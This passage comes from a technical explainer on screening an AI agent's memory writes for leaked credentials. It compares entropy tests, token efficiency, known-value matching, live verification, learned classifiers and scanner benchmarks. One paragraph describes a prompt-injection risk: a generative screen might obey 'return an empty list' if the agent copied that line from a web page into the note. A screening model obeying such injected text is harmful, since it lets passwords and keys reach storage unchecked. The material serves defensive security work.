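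GitHub's prefixed tokens have a much stronger check because their last six characters encode a 32-bit checksum, which a scanner can recompute without contacting GitHub. Each of those characters has 62 possible values, so a made-up token has the right ending about once in 57 billion tries. Microsoft's *GitHub personal access token* notes that a checksum lets its scanner identify a value without a keyword nearby. Passwords have no checksum, and no one outside Amazon has found one in AWS key IDs.

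### Measuring entropy

For strings with neither a known prefix nor a checksum, many scanners estimate how random the characters look. They use a formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The result, in bits per character, is zero if one character fills the whole string and highest if every character occurs equally often.

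Meli and colleagues contrast the plausible key ID `AKIAIMW6ASF43DFX57X9` with the obvious dummy `AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX`. Both have 20 characters and match the regex. In the plausible one, A occurs three times, I, F and X twice each, and 11 other characters once:

(3/20) log₂(20/3) + 3 × (2/20) log₂(20/2) + 11 × (1/20) log₂ 20 = 0.4105 + 0.9966 + 2.3771 ≈ 3.78 bits

In the dummy, X occurs seven times, A and E three times each, K twice and five letters once:

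(7/20) log₂(20/7) + 2 × (3/20) log₂(20/3) + (2/20) log₂(20/2) + 5 × (1/20) log₂ 20 = 0.5301 + 0.8211 + 0.3322 + 1.0805 ≈ 2.76 bits

A threshold of 3.5 bits, which Gitleaks uses for generic secrets, separates the two. It does much worse on other strings:

| String | Length | Entropy | Highest possible | Above 3.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `AKIAIMW6ASF43DFX57X9` (plausible key ID) | 20 | 3.78 | 4.32 | Yes |
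| `AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX` (dummy) | 20 | 2.76 | 4.32 | No |
| `ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRST` (alphabet) | 20 | 4.32 | 4.32 | Yes |
| `k7Vq2xLm9T` (Marta's password) | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 | No |
| `0e2b3d4e3dec5f38ae95f62519eb2736f73c0b` (code change) | 38 | 3.82 | 4.00 | Yes |
| `2b95710rD1e6287e69Z8f2E24373449d879b70c7601B3x9` (random-looking) | 47 | 4.12 | 5.55 | Yes |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` (English) | 23 | 4.09 | 4.52 | Yes |

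The generic rule in *generic.toml* accepts values of ten or more characters but also sets an entropy threshold of 3.5 bits per character. A string of n characters can have at most log₂ n bits per character, which it reaches if no character repeats, so only strings of at least 12 characters can exceed the threshold. Marta's ten-character password has no repeated characters, but its entropy is still only about 3.32. The rule therefore captures her password from the `PGPASSWORD` command and then discards it. Lowering the threshold to 3.3 would keep the password but admit many more harmless strings.

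A string's alphabet also limits its entropy. Hexadecimal text uses only 16 characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits per character, however long the string is. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary text can therefore exclude every hexadecimal key. A lower threshold also flags the identifiers of code changes, which Basak and colleagues found in large numbers among the false alarms. Entropy tests can't distinguish these identifiers from GitHub's old tokens, since both are random hexadecimal strings.

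The last two rows of the table are also from Basak and colleagues, who use them to show that English can look as random as a key. They conclude that the English string scores higher, at 4.11 bits against 4.08 for the random-looking one. Recomputing gives 4.09 for the English string and 4.12 for the random-looking one, so they appear to have swapped the values. Their point still holds, because no practical threshold could separate strings that differ by 0.03 bits.

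Meli and colleagues justify the entropy test partly by noting that English has only about one bit of entropy per letter. That estimate accounts for how well the preceding letters predict the next one. The formula above ignores order, so it gives long English text slightly more than 4 bits per letter. For the same reason, it gives the alphabet the maximum score, even though the sequence isn't random.

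GitHub uses "entropy" in yet another sense when it says that its new format raised the entropy of one type of token from 160 to 178 bits. This figure describes how many different tokens GitHub could generate, and therefore how hard they are to guess. A scanner can't measure that from a single string.

### Three filters for candidates

Meli and colleagues tried to make up for these weaknesses by combining entropy with two other tests. They apply the following steps to each string that matches one of their patterns:

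1. Compute its entropy. Reject it if the result is more than three standard deviations from the mean of all candidates of the same type.
2. Reject it if it contains an English word of five or more letters, from a list of 2,298 words that are common in code.
3. Reject it if it contains a run of four or more characters that repeat (`AAAA`), ascend (`ABCD`) or descend (`DCBA`).
4. Otherwise accept it as valid.

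Comparing each candidate with others of its type avoids using a single entropy threshold for keys of different lengths and alphabets. If the 16 characters after AKIA were random, AWS key IDs would have a mean entropy of about 3.7 bits and a standard deviation a little under 0.2, which puts the lower limit at about 3.2. The dummy fails this test because its entropy is 2.76 bits, well below the limit. It also fails the word test because it contains "EXAMPLE", but it passes the third test because its longest run is only three Xs.

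The method needs a collection of candidates that are nearly all genuine, or the mean and standard deviation won't describe real keys. A write-time screen receives one item at a time, so its developer would have to calculate the limits beforehand from other data, separately for each type of key.

Meli and colleagues tested the filters on RSA private keys because a program can independently check their internal structure. The filters correctly classified 24,935 of 25,437 keys from GitHub's live search, or 98%. Only 67 of the keys were invalid, so accepting every key would have been more accurate, at 99.7%. The filters caught 17 of the invalid keys and wrongly rejected 452 valid ones.

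The length of RSA keys probably explains most of the wrong rejections. A typical RSA key has about 1,600 characters, and a random Base64 string of that length has about a 1.6% chance of containing a run such as `AAAA` or `ABCD`, close to the 1.8% of valid keys that the filters rejected. For the 16 characters after AKIA, the chance is only about 0.1%, so the third filter is much less likely to wrongly reject short keys than long ones.

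All three filters are designed for machine-generated secrets. People often build passwords from words and runs of digits, which the second and third filters reject.

### Counting tokens instead of characters

Zach Rice, who wrote Gitleaks, has since started a successor, Betterleaks. In *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks*, he presents a replacement for entropy that uses a tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a language model. Betterleaks also decodes text encoded two or three times, which helps with the Base64 problem.

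The method relies on byte-pair encoding, a common way of building a tokenizer. Starting from single bytes, the procedure repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often next to each other in a large body of text. Common words end up as one piece, or token, while a string that rarely occurs in ordinary text breaks into many. Rice's *Rare Not Random* turns this into a score called token efficiency:

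token efficiency = number of characters / number of tokens

The name of Rice's blog, `lookingatcomputer`, has 17 characters and three tokens, so it scores 5.7 characters per token. The made-up GitHub token `ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY` has 24 characters and 22 tokens, so it scores 1.1. Betterleaks discards candidates that score 2.5 or more. Unlike entropy, the score doesn't automatically fall for short strings. The password `mcjrx4` has only 2.58 bits of entropy, but its six characters make four tokens, so it scores 1.5 and Betterleaks keeps it.

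Rice compared the two measures on CredData, a collection of labelled secrets and harmless strings from real repositories. Token efficiency kept 98.6% of the secrets, compared with 70.4% for entropy, and let through far fewer harmless strings. The comparison somewhat favours token efficiency, because Rice chose its cut-off of 2.5 after looking at the same data, while the 3.5-bit cut-off for entropy came from Gitleaks. It also covers only the choice among strings already extracted from the code, not the harder task of finding them.

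Passwords made of words, such as `password123` and `chibearsfan123`, are still hard to detect because they split into a few long tokens, as ordinary text does. Betterleaks also discards any candidate that contains a word of five or more letters from its word list, however random the rest is. Ordinary words in languages other than English can be mistaken for secrets. The tokenizer splits the nine-letter Polish word *szczęście* (happiness) into four tokens, and the resulting 2.25 letters per token is below the cut-off for a secret.

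Marta's password would need at least five tokens to remain a candidate, and such an irregular string almost certainly has more. Whether Betterleaks then reports it depends on the entropy threshold, because token efficiency has not entirely replaced entropy. *Express YourCELf*, also by Rice, gives a typical filter that discards a value if its entropy is 3.5 bits or less or if its token efficiency is too high. That filter would discard the password, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits. The password would pass the generic rule in the full CredData test, for which Rice lowered the entropy threshold to 2.73 bits.

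### Looking for known credentials

Many of the credentials an agent could leak are already in the environment variables or password store of the organisation that runs it, so a screen can search each memory write for those exact values. If `k7Vq2xLm9T` is one of those values, the screen finds it in a command, a connection string or an ordinary sentence, without needing a keyword or any minimum entropy. Exact matching is therefore especially useful for database passwords, which the other methods often miss.

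The search finds only values on the list, so it misses a password that Marta pastes in if nobody has registered it. It also misses encoded copies unless it looks for the common encodings of each value. In a web address, for example, an `@` inside a password becomes `%40`. False alarms are rare for long random values, but if someone has chosen "invoices" as a password, the screen will flag much of what the agent writes about the project.

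The list contains live secrets, so anyone who breaks into the screen gets all of them. Storing hashes (fixed-length fingerprints) of the secrets instead reduces this risk. The screen then hashes every stretch of the note that is as long as a known secret and compares the results with the stored hashes. For a note of 2,000 characters and secrets of 15 different lengths, that takes just under 30,000 hashes, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. An attacker who steals the hashes can still guess weak passwords and check each guess, unless the screen computes the hashes with a secret key that it keeps elsewhere.

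Blocking a write can also reveal information. If an attacker can make the agent write a guess to memory and learn whether the screen blocked it, a block confirms that the guess is a real credential. This attack is hopeless against a long random key but feasible against a password like `invoicing2026`.

### Asking the provider

A scanner can also check whether a key is live by using it. Leon recalls in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that scanners in 2019 relied on entropy and a few patterns, and that security teams wanted reports of working credentials only. For an AWS key, TruffleHog calls GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity behind the key and changes nothing in the account. The call needs both the key ID and the secret access key. According to TruffleHog's documentation, verification eliminates false positives. This is nearly true if the aim is to find working keys, but a working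 key may still be harmless, for instance if someone created it as a public demonstration.

Marking a live key as invalid is a more serious error, and it can happen because a check can fail for reasons unrelated to the key. Betterleaks distinguishes six results: valid, invalid, revoked, error, unknown and needs validation, which is for promising candidates it hasn't tried. In a simplified example in *Express YourCELf*, it sends a GitHub app token to GitHub and counts status code 200 as valid, 401 or 403 as invalid and anything else as unknown. On many services, 403 can also mean that a working key lacks permission for that request, so a screen that stored everything marked invalid would store some live keys.

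Meli and colleagues refused to test any of the keys they found because they were concerned that a request could cost the owner money, use up a limited quota or return private information. Datadog, which runs such checks commercially, uses only requests that return no sensitive data. An organisation that tests its own keys has fewer ethical worries than researchers testing strangers' keys, but it often can't tell whose key its screen has found, because a user may have pasted in a client's key.

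A live check can also send a secret to the wrong company. The Strava rule matches any 40 lowercase letters and digits near the word "strava", and GitHub's old tokens have the same form. If a note mentions Strava next to such a token, the check would send a GitHub credential to Strava. AWS avoids this problem because its requests carry a signature computed with the secret access key, not the key itself.

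When the check runs before every memory write, the agent also has to wait for another company's server, and someone has to decide what happens if that server doesn't respond. The delay brings little benefit if the pattern was already specific, since an agent rarely needs to remember even an expired key. A live check is more useful after the screen has stopped the write, to find out whether the owner must replace the key immediately. Marta's database password has no provider that could check it, so the screen would have to log in to the invoicing database itself. If a firewall blocked the connection, the attempt wouldn't show whether the password worked.

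## How do learned classifiers recognise sensitive text?

Suppose Marta's agent tries to save the note "the staging password is the dog's name plus 1987". Staging is a private copy of the invoicing program that the team uses for tests. The generic rule in *generic.toml* doesn't match the note, because it has no assignment sign. A regex for the word "password" would match, but it would also flag "the password page needs a new logo". Searching for known credentials fails too, because the actual password, which might be `Biscuit1987`, isn't in the note. Anyone who knows the dog's name can still work out the password, and the agent may have stored that name in another record.

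A learned classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, can use the meaning of the surrounding words as well as the shape of the value. GitHub divides the work in this way. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) describes patterns for secrets with a recognisable structure and an AI model for those without one, such as passwords. Three designs are common:

| Design | Input | Output | Training data |
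| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate classifier | A string found by a regex, with the text around it | "Secret" or "not a secret" | Regex matches that people have labelled as secret or harmless |
| Token classifier | The whole note | A label for every word or part of a word | Texts with the start, end and type of each sensitive span marked |
| Generative model | Instructions and the whole note | A written list of sensitive spans | None for a general model; otherwise texts paired with correct lists |

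### Judging candidates

A candidate classifier works in three steps:

1. Regexes extract candidate strings from the text.
2. A program cuts out a stretch of text around each candidate.
3. The model receives the candidate with this context and accepts or rejects it.

Early classifiers used hand-chosen features such as entropy. In *Automated Detection of Password Leakage from Public GitHub Repositories* (2023), Feng, Yan and colleagues used neural networks to look for passwords because existing tools focused on secrets with distinctive formats.

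Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used large language models to classify strings as secrets or harmless. The strings came from SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 candidates that 761 regexes had extracted from 818 public GitHub repositories. Its creators had labelled each candidate by hand, 15,084 of them as secrets. Rahman and colleagues kept a window of 200 characters around each candidate. They trained on 12,000 secrets and 12,000 harmless strings and tested on a separate 1,500 of each.

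The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, achieved the best F1 score, 0.9852, after fine-tuning (further training) on the labelled candidates. With only instructions, the same model scored 0.41 and did little better than guessing. A few worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 0.79. The small fine-tuned model also beat GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024 from OpenAI, which scored 0.94 with examples.

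The fine-tuned model raised 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets, for a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 97.5% on secrets. These counts imply an F1 of 0.986, slightly above the reported figure, perhaps because they come from a different run. The recall covers only secrets that one of the 761 regexes had already matched, since SecretBench contains no others. The precision would be lower in notes where secrets are rare. Some of the misses came from differing definitions, such as certain public keys that SecretBench labels as sensitive but the model classified as harmless.

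The result mostly concerns machine-generated keys, because only 150 of the 15,084 secrets (1%) are in the password category. The model also did not flag a login function that contained the password `password`. Rahman and colleagues count this as correct because the value lacks the randomness of a real secret. But people choose such passwords, and a model that has learned to ignore them may also miss `Biscuit1987`.

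The note about the dog never reaches a candidate classifier, because the regexes extract nothing from it. A looser regex could send the classifier every sentence that contains "password". The classifier could then classify the note, but its training data would have included few examples like it.

### Labelling every word

A token classifier needs no candidates:

1. A tokenizer splits the note into tokens.
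2. For each token, the model computes a score for every possible label.
3. A decoder chooses the best sequence of labels and joins neighbouring tokens into spans.

If each word is one token, the ideal output for the note would be:

| the | staging | password | is | the | dog's | name | plus | 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O | O | O | O | B-secret | I-secret | I-secret | I-secret | E-secret |

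B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end, S a span of a single token, and O everything outside a span. A screen could use these marks to remove the last five words and keep the rest.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model released in April 2026, uses this design. OpenAI (2026) started with a small text-generating model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that scores 33 labels (four marks for each of eight categories, plus O). Each layer of Privacy Filter uses up to 128 tokens on either side of the current one, whereas a text generator can use only the tokens before it. The words "is my landline number" can therefore help identify the number before them. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token, because each layer activates four of its 128 small subnetworks at a time.

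The decoder uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring label sequence that obeys the rules. One rule is that E (end) can't come directly after O (outside), because a span can't end before it begins. Choosing each label separately could break these rules and leave parts of a password unmarked.

The eight categories are:

- names of private individuals, including usernames
- addresses and specific locations associated with a private person
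- personal email addresses
- private phone numbers
- private web addresses and IP addresses
- dates that identify a person, such as a date of birth
- account numbers, including those of bank accounts and cards
- secrets, such as passwords and API keys

None of the model's labels covers health. In Marta's original note, the model might mark her name and the password but leave "diabetes clinic" unmarked, unless it labelled the clinic as a private location. OpenAI designed the model to preserve context that isn't strongly linked to a person. A developer who wants a health category has to fine-tune the model, because its labels can't be changed at run time.

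OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on public and synthetic text. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled the public text that had no labels. To make the synthetic text, OpenAI inserted values in many formats into natural sentences and discarded examples that failed automatic checks.

It's hard to predict whether Privacy Filter would mark the dog's name and the year, because together they describe a password without stating it. The word "password" just before them should help. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested the model on short artificial examples. The model found 71% of secrets when a phrase naming the type came immediately before the value, 42% when the phrase came after it and 36% when there was no phrase.

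Clues help less when they are far from the sensitive text. In another test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Recall falls as the distance between the two grows, which OpenAI attributes to a shortage of such examples in training. The architecture also limits how far information can travel. If each of the model's eight layers reaches 128 tokens, the limit is 1,024 tokens in either direction, although the model accepts inputs of 128,000 tokens.

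OpenAI says the model is also less reliable on uncommon names, new credential formats, secrets split by surrounding punctuation, and text in languages other than English. Hashes and sample keys can cause false alarms. OpenAI recommends keeping human review for sensitive uses such as medicine and law, and warns against treating the model as a guarantee of anonymity.

### Writing a list

A generative model produces its answer as text:

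1. A prompt defines what counts as sensitive, asks for a list and includes the note.
2. The model writes the list, one token at a time.
3. A program searches the note for each listed string to find its position.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, used GPT-4o in this way, with instructions but no labelled examples. Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models for MemPrivacy on about 26,000 examples, then trained them on 1,000 more with F1 as the reward. For the note about the dog, a good answer would be:

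```
[{"text": "the dog's name plus 1987", "type": "password"}]
```

A capable model would probably recognise the password, but the third step is less reliable. If the model writes "dog's name + 1987", the search finds nothing, because the note has "plus" instead of "+". The program might then store the note unchanged even though the model recognised the password. If the model lists only "1987", the program might also remove a matching invoice number. A cautious screen would reject the whole note whenever a listed string is missing from it or occurs more than once.

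Developers can change what a generative model flags by editing the prompt, for example to "keep allergies but list other health details". This is useful for personal data, because users want different things remembered. But the model receives the note in the same input as its instructions, so if the agent has copied "return an empty list" from a web page into the note, the model might follow that instruction.

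### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers give each item a score between 0 and 1, and the screen flags items that score at or above a decision threshold. Suppose a classifier gives five sensitive notes scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.31, and five harmless notes scores of 0.88, 0.55, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.04.

| Threshold | Notes flagged | Sensitive notes among them | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
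| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, because everything already flagged stays flagged. Precision usually falls, but it can also rise, as it does here from 67% to 75% when the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.8.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a note has probability p of being sensitive, storing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × C_alarm. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

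p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a false alarm wastes one hour of work and a leaked password takes 199 hours to deal with, the screen should refuse any note with more than a 0.5% chance of containing a password. The threshold should be much higher for a gluten allergy that the user wants the agent to remember.

This calculation requires calibrated scores, which means that about 20% of notes with a score of 0.2, for example, are sensitive. A model trained on equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings, like the one from Rahman and colleagues, would probably give scores that are too high when few notes contain secrets.

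Developers can adjust Privacy Filter through six numbers rather than a single threshold. The decoder adds these numbers to the score of a label sequence, for example when a span begins. Suppose the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.74 for O and 0.25 for a one-token secret. The decoder works with logarithms, which are −0.30 and −1.39, so O leads by 1.09. If a developer adds 1.5 for starting a span and leaves everything else at zero, the secret label leads by 0.41. This setting marks more text throughout, which raises recall but lowers precision.

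A generative model that only lists the sensitive text it finds provides no score to adjust. Changing the prompt can shift the balance between precision and recall, but the effect is hard to predict. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o one worked example, it had 98% recall and 86% precision. With several examples, precision rose to 93% but recall fell to 95%.

### Combining patterns with a model

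Running a model on every note takes a lot of computation. A cascade reduces this by searching for patterns first and having the model judge only the matches. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a similar arrangement in which both stages involve AI. A language model checks each candidate using selected information about how the code uses it, such as whether a program later sends the value in an authentication header. The check removed 75.76% of alerts that customers had confirmed as false alarms, above the target of 65%. The test contained only false alarms, so it can't measure how many real secrets the check would discard. An agent's notes would also provide fewer clues about how a password is used, because they rarely include the program that uses it.

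Like an entropy test, the model in a cascade can only remove candidates, so the cascade's recall is a product:

R_cascade = R_patterns × R_model

Here R_model is the share of the secrets among the candidates that the model correctly accepts. If the patterns find 60 of 100 secrets and the model accepts 97.5% of those 60, the cascade finds 58 or 59. Even a perfect model would raise this only to 60.

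Patterns can miss a large share of secrets. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 51.8% of the working credentials found in a search of 224 million public repositories had a form that GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets, does not recognise. A cascade that began with the same patterns could find at most 48.2% of those credentials. The 51.8% figure probably overstates the share that patterns miss, because push protection had already kept some recognisable credentials out of the repositories. But Truffle Security counted only credentials it could test with the issuing service, which probably excludes many passwords like Marta's.

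A screen can avoid this limit by using patterns only to refuse notes that contain a known key format, and sending all other notes to a model. A secret then gets through only if both stages miss it. If the patterns have 60% recall, the model has 80% and their misses are independent, the combined recall is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%. The real gain would be smaller, since a password with no label near it is hard for both to detect. The screen then has a chance of catching the note about the dog, but the model has to process nearly every note, and its false alarms add to those from the patterns.

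### Speed, cost and consistency

The fine-tuned Llama model took 0.19 seconds per candidate on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. It would need about 5.2 hours to check all 97,479 candidates in SecretBench, but checking a note with two candidates would delay the agent by less than half a second.

A token classifier labels the whole note in one pass, while a generative model needs another pass for every token it writes. Chen and colleagues measured 0.34 seconds for Privacy Filter, about 2 seconds for their own 4-billion-parameter model and 33 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large general model from Google. The Gemini figure presumably includes network and server delays.

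GitHub has also moved to a cheaper model. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes a password detector that became generally available in October 2024. Two years later, GitHub introduced a model built to detect secrets, and Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, report an 86% drop in median scan time. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, reports that the new model uses ModernBERT, an open model suited to classifying text, and costs less to run. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) describes the extension of AI detection to push protection, where a developer has to wait for the result, just as an agent waits for a memory write.

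A model can also classify the same secret differently from one note to the next. Rahman and colleagues found identical strings that their model accepted in one piece of code and rejected in another. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most probable token each time, but small changes in the surrounding text can still change the classification. Suppose an agent tries to save the same password in 20 differently worded notes, and the screen misses it 2.5% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one note gets through is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A screen can reduce this risk by keeping a keyed hash of every secret it has caught and refusing any later note that contains the same value.

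### The privacy cost of remote checking

A screen that uses a remote model sends the text, including any password in it, to another computer. The provider may log the request, and Chen and colleagues warn that plaintext in cloud logs can remain accessible long after the conversation. If the same provider already runs the agent's main model, it has probably received the password anyway, and the check mainly adds another copy. Using a different provider adds another company from which the password could leak, as Cursor's traces leaked from storage that Cursor shared with a supplier.

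Running the model locally avoids this exposure. OpenAI presents this as a main advantage of Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a single workstation, partly for organisations that can't send their code to outside companies.

If only a remote model is accurate enough, the screen can hide the values that patterns have found before sending the note to it. Instead of `PGPASSWORD=k7Vq2xLm9T`, it could send `PGPASSWORD=[10 letters and digits]`, and the model could still recognise the value as a password from its label. This doesn't work for the note about the dog, because its sensitive part is in ordinary words that the patterns can't find. The provider would receive the whole note.

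## How accurate are secret scanners on code repositories?

Most tests of secret scanners use public code, because anyone can download it and it contains many real keys. Researchers report precision ranging from about 1% to over 99%. Part of the gap is due to the scanners, but the tests also look for different kinds of secrets, and nobody has a complete list of the secrets in a large body of code to check a scanner against. Results from before 2025 describe old versions of the scanners, so they are mainly of historical interest.

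### Keys with distinctive formats (2019)

The highest figure comes from Meli and colleagues, who looked only for keys with distinctive formats. For nearly six months, from October 2017 to April 2018, they queried GitHub's search engine every half hour for new files likely to contain keys. They also searched a snapshot of about 3.4 million repositories with open-source licences. Together, the two sources yielded about 200,000 different keys from more than 100,000 repositories.

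In the files from the search engine, their patterns matched 134,887 different strings, and they judged 133,934 of these, or 99.29%, to be valid keys. For the snapshot they report 98.93%. They judged validity using their filters for entropy, English words and character sequences, and never tried a key. A key that its owner had revoked years earlier would therefore count as valid, and so would a random string made up in the right format. The figure does show that patterns for distinctive formats rarely match obvious dummies.

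Meli and colleagues could not measure recall, because nobody knows how many secrets GitHub contains. They estimate that their half-hourly searches captured 98.92% of the files that continuous searching would have returned. This is a share of search results, not of all secrets, and it excludes secrets for which they had no query or pattern, including all passwords.

Meli and colleagues reviewed 240 matches by hand, half of them AWS key IDs and half RSA private keys, to estimate how many of the keys were harmless, such as those published for use in software tests. Two people read the file and repository around each match, and a third settled disagreements. Four matches turned out not to be keys, and five remained undecided. From the rest, the researchers estimated that 89% of all the keys they had found were sensitive (94% of the API keys and 76% of the private keys). Precision was therefore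 closer to 89% than to 99% for someone looking only for keys whose leak does harm. The 89% estimate itself assumes that AWS keys are typical of all API keys.

About 6% of the keys disappeared within an hour of discovery and 12% within a day, but 81% were still public after 16 days. The developers who removed a key left it in the repository's history. A new file appeared in GitHub's search results after a median of 20 seconds, so even a quick deletion often came too late to keep the key out of them.

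Meli and colleagues also ran the then-current version of TruffleHog on the keys they had found. It detected only 25% of the keys from the search engine and 29% of those from the snapshot, mostly because it had few patterns. By 2022, TruffleHog had 751 patterns.

### SecretBench (2023)

To compare scanners, researchers needed a shared set of labelled examples. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023), in *SecretBench*, followed five steps to build the collection that Rahman and colleagues later used:

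1. They searched about 2.9 million repositories with 761 regexes, 751 from TruffleHog and ten from Meli and colleagues. About 2.2 million repositories had at least one match.
2. They removed copies, inactive projects and projects with a single contributor or fewer than 20 commits, which left 89,070.
3. An algorithm picked a small set of repositories in which each common pattern matched at least ten times and each rare one at least twice. This gave 818 repositories.
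4. TruffleHog and Gitleaks scanned the full history of these repositories and reported 97,479 candidates.
5. Two of the researchers labelled every candidate and accepted 15,084 as true secrets.

The two labellers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). The researchers did not test whether any of the secrets worked, but they asked 200 developers whether the labels on their own code were right. Of the 56 who replied, 44 agreed, 6 disagreed and 6 weren't sure.

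The third step made the collection varied but not typical. Private keys make up 38% of the true secrets. Of the candidates, 15% are true secrets, but this is not the base rate of secrets in code, because the candidates are strings that two scanners flagged in repositories chosen for their matches.

### Nine scanners on the same repositories (2023)

Basak and colleagues ran five open-source and four commercial scanners on the 818 repositories and measured recall in two ways. The stricter measure counts how many of the 15,084 occurrences of secrets a scanner reports in the right commit, file and line. The looser measure counts how many of the 4,457 different secrets it finds at least once somewhere in the repository. The looser measure is enough if the owner only needs to know which keys to replace.

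| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, anywhere in the repository | Recall, exact place | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 3% | 0.48 |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 86% | 0.60 |
| "Commercial X" (unnamed) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 22% | 0.32 |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 23% | 0.26 |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 31% | 0.11 |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% | 4% | 0.08 |
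| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% | not measured | 0.04 |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 1% | 67% | not measured | 0.02 |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 1% | 38% | 1% | 0.02 |

F1 combines precision with the more lenient measure of recall. No scanner did well on both precision and recall. SpectralOps found two thirds of the secrets but raised about 324 alerts for every correct one, and few developers would read through that many.

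The paper's text gives the recall of GitHub's scanner as 6%, but its table gives 36%. Only 36% fits the F1 score of 0.48, since a recall of 6% would give an F1 score of 0.11. Even 36% may be too high. The scanner raised 1,292 correct alerts, but the researchers counted 1,606 different secrets as found, so some alerts must have counted for more than one secret. If each alert had counted once, recall would have been at most 29%.

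The method of comparison probably explains the surplus. Scanners print the same secret in different ways, for instance with or without line breaks, so Basak and colleagues accepted approximate matches, using two measures of similarity. Unrelated long random strings that use the same alphabet can pass such a test, so a scanner that found one private key might get credit for others in the same repository. Basak and colleagues checked a sample of 100 reported secrets from each scanner and found 97% of the labels correct, but they did not check how many secrets each report was counted for.

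Two of the products, Commercial X and SpectralOps, use machine learning and had precision of only 25% and 1%. The study didn't test either product without machine learning, so these results don't show that it lowered their precision. The results also predate the models that scanners use now.

TruffleHog's 6% precision was measured without live checks. When Basak and colleagues set it to report only secrets it could verify with the provider, precision rose to 90%, but the number of reports fell to 611. About 550 of these were correct, or at most 12% of the 4,457 secrets. Some of the missed secrets were expired keys, which live checks are meant to exclude but the benchmark counts as true secrets. The remaining false alarms included dummy server addresses with "password" as the password.

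### Errors and types of secret

Basak and colleagues examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each scanner and found that specific patterns made mistakes as well as generic ones. For example, specific patterns flagged two strings as real secrets: a dummy key for the payment company Stripe, made of the right prefix and a row of ones, and the opening line of a private key with no key after it.

Some misses came from efforts to avoid false alarms. Ggshield skipped HTML files for this reason, but those files contain 1,337 (9%) of the true secrets in SecretBench. Other scanners lacked rules for particular services, and nobody had updated Whispers' rules since August 2021.

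Recall varied greatly with the type of secret. The following figures count a secret as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository:

| Type | Different secrets | GitHub's scanner | Gitleaks | TruffleHog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private keys | 2,800 | 33% | 99% | 59% |
| API keys | 641 | 38% | 75% | 33% |
| Authentication keys and tokens | 537 | 48% | 56% | 58% |
| Generic secrets | 132 | 42% | 94% | 14% |
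| Database and server addresses | 66 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Passwords | 60 | 23% | 85% | 17% |

Gitleaks has an overall recall of 88%, but this would fall to 69% without private keys, which are long and have a fixed opening line. TruffleHog found all but one of the addresses that contain login details, such as Marta's connection string, but only 10 of the 60 passwords. The samples of passwords and addresses are small, so a few more or fewer finds would change the percentages noticeably. GitHub's figure for passwords is also out of date, because GitHub added a model for finding them in 2024.

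Basak and colleagues advise against relying on one scanner because the scanners miss different secrets. Gitleaks found 1,533 secrets that neither TruffleHog nor ggshield reported, and TruffleHog found 438 that the other two missed. The researchers also report that TruffleHog found 76% of ggshield's correct results, while Gitleaks found only 18%. The 18% figure can't be right if it refers to the same 4,457 secrets. Gitleaks missed only 556 of them, so it must have found at least 1,512 of ggshield's 2,068, or 73%. The overlap figures may compare the text that the scanners printed, which can differ for the same secret. The scanners do complement each other, but less than the lowest overlap figures suggest.

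### How a benchmark can favour the scanners that built it

Every candidate in SecretBench came from Gitleaks or TruffleHog, so a secret that both missed isn't in the collection. If another scanner reported such a secret, Basak and colleagues would have counted it as a false alarm because it matched nothing in SecretBench.

Suppose some files contain 100 secrets. Scanner A finds 60 and scanner B finds 40, with 20 in common, so a benchmark made from their results contains 80 secrets. Scanner C raises 50 alerts, of which 40 are real secrets, but only 24 of these are in the benchmark.

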